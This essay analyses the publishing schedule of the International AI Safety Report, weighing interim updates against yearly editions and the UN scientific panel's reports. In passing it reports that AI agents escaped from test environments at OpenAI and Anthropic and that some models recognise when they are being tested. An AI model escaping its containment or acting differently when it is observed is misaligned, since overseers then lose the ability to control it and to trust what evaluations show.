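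The statement that most risk management is voluntary now needs qualifying. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), in June and July 2026 OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over their cyber capabilities. Access to a model in the United States is therefore no longer always the company's decision. The edition's executive summary mentions new legal requirements but not government restrictions on access to particular models.

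Bengio and colleagues wrote in the edition that progress by 2030 might slow, continue or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research. In the Chair's note on o3, in January 2025, Bengio had already called for a better understanding of how developers' use of AI affects the speed of further development.

AI Forecast Ledger reports that in November 2026, METR found Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. The finding is based on a set of benchmarks and may not apply to the length of tasks AI can complete. If it did, the ninefold growth over 14 months would become about eightyfold, and reports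 published on any fixed schedule would become outdated much faster.

This finding would be hard to check in a future edition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Hiscott and colleagues report in their August issue that the White House has also decided not to publish its framework for assessing the capabilities of advanced models. The Report's writers can shorten the delay for published research, but they cannot summarise evidence that nobody outside a company or government has seen.

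If a Key Update had appeared around 20 October 2026, on the previous year's timetable, a 44-day lag would have put its cut-off in early September. It could have covered the escapes and the US restrictions, but not METR's assessment of Anthropic or the Linux result. Without an update, the Report won't cover any of the four until a third full edition, if there is one. If that edition comes out on 3 February 2027, the evidence in the 2026 edition will be 430 days old by then, five days older than the first edition's would have been at the same stage without any updates.

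## The arguments over an annual report with updates

The age of the Report's evidence is a reason to publish more often only if newer evidence would help someone and the extra work is worth it. The argument for combining a yearly edition with shorter updates has three premises:

1. Policymakers need an account of the evidence on AI that is current and that countries share.
2. A yearly volume cannot stay current until the next one appears.
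3. Short updates can keep the account current at an acceptable cost in experts' time and in accuracy.

If all three are true, the Report should issue both, unless someone else already supplies what the updates would.

In their Transformer article, Bengio and colleagues argue mostly for the second premise, and some governments agree. On 19 June 2026 the EU's delegate told the UN General Assembly that AI was changing faster than annual reporting cycles, and asked what the UN's new scientific panel on AI could offer between its yearly reports. Indonesia's delegate asked how the panel would keep its assessments timely. Both questions appear in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatically generated record. These questions are better evidence of demand than an article by the people who write the updates, but they don't show that officials would use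 interim reports, and there is little public sign that officials used the two Key Updates.

### Slow decisions and fast trends

One objection to the first premise is that governments decide too slowly for a few months to matter. The UN panel is an example. The General Assembly agreed to create it in September 2024, settled its terms in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, more than 21 months after the original decision. An institution this slow could surely have waited from October to February for the 2026 edition.

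But slow decisions depend on forecasts, and a forecast can go badly wrong if the trend behind it is out of date. Suppose a legislature is drafting rules that will take effect in two years. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Over 24 months, the two ends of that range give very different results:

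2^(24/7) ≈ 11 times and 2^(24/4) = 64 times

By comparison, six-month-old evidence understates the current task length by a factor of 2.8 at most. The legislature therefore gains more from a better estimate of the trend than from the latest score. The First Key Update gave a faster pace for 2025, which the 2026 edition's projections did not. A two-year extrapolation is not very reliable, but the drafters have to assume some rate of progress.

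Slow processes also have deadlines. South Korea's delegate asked to see the UN panel's report before governments met in Geneva on 6 July, and the panel released it five days before the meeting. That left delegations little time to read it, consult their governments and change their positions. Slightly older evidence may be more useful if it arrives two months earlier.

The objection is stronger for governments at the other extreme, which act within days. When US officials asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6, they wanted time to assess the model themselves. Even an up-to-date public summary of earlier research could not have replaced that assessment. Updates mainly help people between these extremes, who prepare laws, budgets or negotiating positions over months and cannot test the models.

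### What goes out of date within a year

Bengio told the General Assembly that studies of AI's impact take months or years to carry out and publish, which is a reason to doubt that more frequent reports would contain much new evidence.

The UN panel's report came out 148 days after the 2026 edition and covers some of the same subjects, so comparing the two shows how much changed in part of a year. The best score on the FrontierMath mathematics problems was about 25% in the edition and 88% in the panel's report. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the reported score rose from "over 80%" to around 95%. Some of the difference may come from how the testers ran the models, but the edition's figures for both tests were clearly of little use by July.

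The evidence on jobs had hardly changed. The panel cited two studies from 2025. A US study found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while a study of Danish data found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The 2026 edition had already described the same contrast between early-career workers and the overall labour market.

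AI capabilities change faster than AI's effects on jobs, which is a reason to publish short updates on a few fast-moving subjects. An update that covered everything would mostly report no change. The full edition is still worth keeping, because readers can't make sense of a list of changes without a complete account to compare it with, and the slow-moving subjects need proper treatment once a year.

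### Late updates and missed events

Both Key Updates came out late in the cycle, the second only 70 days before the 2026 edition, so it is fair to ask whether readers would have lost much by waiting. A simple model gives a rough answer. If an update appears t days after one edition, and the next edition follows on day 370, the update makes the newest evidence about t days fresher for the remaining 370 − t days. Its total benefit is then proportional to:

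t × (370 − t)

The benefit of an update is largest halfway through the cycle, on day 185. The First Key Update, on day 259, achieved 84% of the maximum, and the Second, on day 300 in November, achieved 61%. Bunching therefore caused a moderate loss, even for the Second.

The model counts every day equally, which is probably wrong. Officials preparing for the New Delhi summit in February may have needed the evidence most in December and January, when the updates were available but the edition was not. That would favor the late dates. But the late dates also meant the writers had to produce three publications within 111 days, and an earlier update would have spread out the work.

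Better spacing does not help with sudden events. Day 185 of the cycle was 2 August 2025, so even an update on the best date in the model would have come just before GPT-5. Similarly, a year later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for the public eight days after the UN panel's report came out, as Hiscott and colleagues report. The restrictions had lasted only weeks, and quarterly reports would probably have described them only after they had ended.

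Officials can get the news itself elsewhere, so it matters less if an update misses it. They are more likely to need an assessment of what the event means, which takes time on any schedule. For urgent cases, there is a precedent in Bengio's note on o3 in the Report's first full edition. A note signed by the Chair carries less authority than a Key Update, but the Chair can use it to warn readers that an earlier judgement may no longer hold. In the summer of 2026, he could have used one to point out that the edition's reassurance about "current systems" predated the agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic.

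### The cost in time and accuracy

The same small group wrote the Key Updates and the core of the 2026 edition. This saves some effort, because studies they read for an update can also go into the edition. But it gives the same people several deadlines in the same months, and an expert with a university job may drop out.

The UN panel's experience suggests that even one report a year, with no interim publications, can be a heavy load. According to UN Transcripts, Bengio told the Assembly that most of the 40 members had two or three meetings a week. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, said every member had spent much more time on the work than expected. The members were also setting up a new institution and had less than five months, so later reports may be easier.

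An update halfway through the cycle might have been easier for the Report's team than the two in autumn. The planning phase for the 2026 edition ran until July 2025, so the writers could have finished a summer update before most of the drafting began. But the team may not have been complete by then.

Speed can also reduce accuracy. The sooner a summary includes a new study, the less time other researchers have had to find its mistakes, and a summary that carries the names of 30 countries can spread a weak result much further than the study would have on its own. Neither Key Update is known to contain a major finding that later proved wrong, but two updates are a small sample.

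Publications can differ even on simple figures. In Transformer, Bengio and colleagues gave the best FrontierMath score at the start of 2025 as about 10%. The UN panel, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, gave 19% for January 2025. Both may be correct for different test conditions, but the rise to 88% is almost ninefold from the first figure and less than fivefold from the second. An official who read both publications could not tell which figure to use.

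A yearly edition can also include results that later fail, and these stay uncorrected for a year. Frequent publication gives the writers more chances to fix mistakes, provided they go back to their earlier claims. A short list in each publication of earlier findings that have since weakened would answer much of this objection and take little work.

Slow, careful consensus also introduces bias. Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, they move toward the centre, so the report represented the panel's minimum level of concern. A consensus report is less likely than a fast update to include a result that turns out to be false, but more likely to omit one that turns out to be true. For a government deciding how to prepare for a severe risk, the omission could be the more harmful mistake.

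### Faster sources

AI developers publish test results when they release a model, and national bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute publish their own findings. Both can do so months before a Key Update, which at best summarises the results. The update adds little for a British minister, who can ask the institute directly.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Uganda's delegate told the Assembly that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI. Morocco's delegate said that governments had until then learned about AI from the companies creating it.

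These governments could read the developers' reports themselves but would have trouble judging them. An independent summary can point out that a score has an unusual success threshold or that a company tested only its own safeguards. It cannot make up for missing data, and the First Key Update drew partly on company sources, so the updates are independent mainly in how they interpret the evidence.

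Giving every government the same text at the same time also has some value. Two delegations that rely on different companies' reports may spend a meeting arguing about what AI can do before they discuss how to respond. A shared update could help them avoid this, but only if both have read it.

### Two designs for a UN panel

Before the UN panel existed, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a more ambitious publication schedule for it. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each. Every group would write a semi-annual report and an update six months later, and a separate committee would turn these into the annual report. A group could also write ad hoc reports on urgent topics chosen by its chair. The groups would publish preliminary drafts first, then final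 reports after consulting the committee.

Morse and colleagues proposed the separate committee because they doubted that the same experts could produce the working group reports, the ad hoc reports and the annual volume in a single year. Their plan needs 60 to 80 people for the groups alone, and they still expected the workload to drive some members out after a short time. They wanted each group to have an institution behind it to preserve knowledge of how the last report was made.

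Publishing drafts, labeled as subject to change, would make the reports available sooner. But people who quote the drafts may leave out that label. Officials and journalists dropped qualifications even from the Report's finished texts, and someone who quotes a draft in March may never look at the final version. Morse and colleagues also saw an opportunity to align the capabilities and risks group with the international AI summits. That would make its reports useful to negotiators, but the reports could bunch together again, which a six-month schedule is supposed to prevent.

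The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a simpler arrangement. The panel's 40 members must produce one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs as they think necessary. The resolution also mentions updates on the panel's work up to twice a year. Unlike the Key Updates, these are discussions between the co-chairs and the Assembly, such as the one on 19 June, and need not contain new evidence.

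| | Key Updates of 2025 | Oxford proposal | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications between yearly reports | Two, on different subjects | A report and an update from each of four groups, plus ad hoc reports | Thematic briefs, if the panel wants them |
| Writers | Mostly the core team of the yearly edition | Separate working groups | The panel that writes the yearly report |
| What sets the date | No published rule | A six-month cycle, or the group's chair for urgent topics | The panel's judgement |
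| Status on release | Final | Preliminary draft, then final | Not specified |

In 2026 the UN panel filled much of the mid-year gap on capabilities. Its report appeared 40% of the way between the 2026 edition and the date a third edition would be due. It cites data from as late as 28 May, so its publication lag was at most 34 days. Besides the new test scores, it covers models that recognise when they are being tested, the difficulty of evaluating AI agents and the weaknesses of existing safeguards. Someone who read the edition in February and the panel's report in July was reasonably up to date.

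Counting on this every year would be risky. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report will come out for a meeting in May 2027. If the Report keeps to its February date, the two will appear about three months apart, followed by a gap of about nine months. The United Nations described the panel as "designed to move with the technology", but the panel is not known to have published a thematic brief by early December 2026.

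The planned briefs also cover other subjects. The EU had asked for briefs on recent developments in AI, cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors, among other topics. Ressa replied with a list that included the environment, child safety, ways of evaluating governance, and uses of AI in fields such as law and finance. The list is not final, but nothing on it would update the Report's chapters on the most capable models. The panel must also avoid military matters, which limits what it can write about weapons.

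The UK's delegate asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report. The UN's *FAQ* answers the general question of duplication by contrasting the panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That description fits the Report poorly, since it has had two full editions, though it has no permanent host. Ressa gave a more informative answer, calling the Report one of the panel's most important sources and saying that the panel had relied on its synthesis. The panel's reference list includes both the 2026 edition and the First Key Update. If the Report stopped, the panel would have to do more of the synthesis itself.

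The Report and the panel can efficiently draw on the same research, but their reliance on the same people is a problem. Bengio has a leading role in both, and Mila, which helps run the Report, says that several members of its community contributed to the panel's report. The United Nations runs the panel's secretariat with help from two of its agencies, so the two bodies have separate administrative staff. But both need senior researchers who can judge new evidence on advanced AI and are willing to attend the meetings, and those researchers' time is scarce.

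The panel elected Bengio on 3 March 2026, four weeks after the 2026 edition came out, and no Key Update is known to have appeared since. His work for the panel may have left him too little time for one, or a summer update may have seemed unnecessary given the panel's July report. The dates fit both explanations equally well. In either case, the panel's work took the place of an update in 2026, but the panel did not take on the task permanently.

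### Reader, review and timing

Whether the Report should continue with updates depends first on who they are for. Officials with a capable national institute have little need for them. The case for updates is strongest for governments that cannot test models and have to prepare a position between editions, but those governments also need to hear about the update and be able to read it. The UN panel published its executive summary in six languages, which probably helps these readers more than publishing a month earlier would.

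It also depends on which parts of the review are essential. If the aim is only to avoid factual mistakes, a handful of specialists can check 30 pages within weeks, and two or three updates a year are realistic. If every update also needs the confidence of governments and groups outside the field, their representatives need time to object. The UN panel let any member record a disagreement at the end of its report. Nobody did, but Ressa said members had spent about a month arguing over the text. A review on that scale would be hard to repeat several times a year.

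The remaining choice is whether to publish updates on fixed dates or in response to events. A fixed date lets officials plan and lets the writers avoid the busiest months before an edition. Publishing in response to events is more useful when something important happens, but someone has to decide which events count, and experts have to be available at short notice. Morse and colleagues wanted the working group on capabilities to propose thresholds for evaluating risk, and the Report's writers could use similar thresholds to decide when to publish an update. These arguments favour one update on capabilities and safeguards at an announced date near the middle of the year, with short signed notes for events that need a faster response. Slow-moving subjects such as labour markets can stay in the yearly edition.
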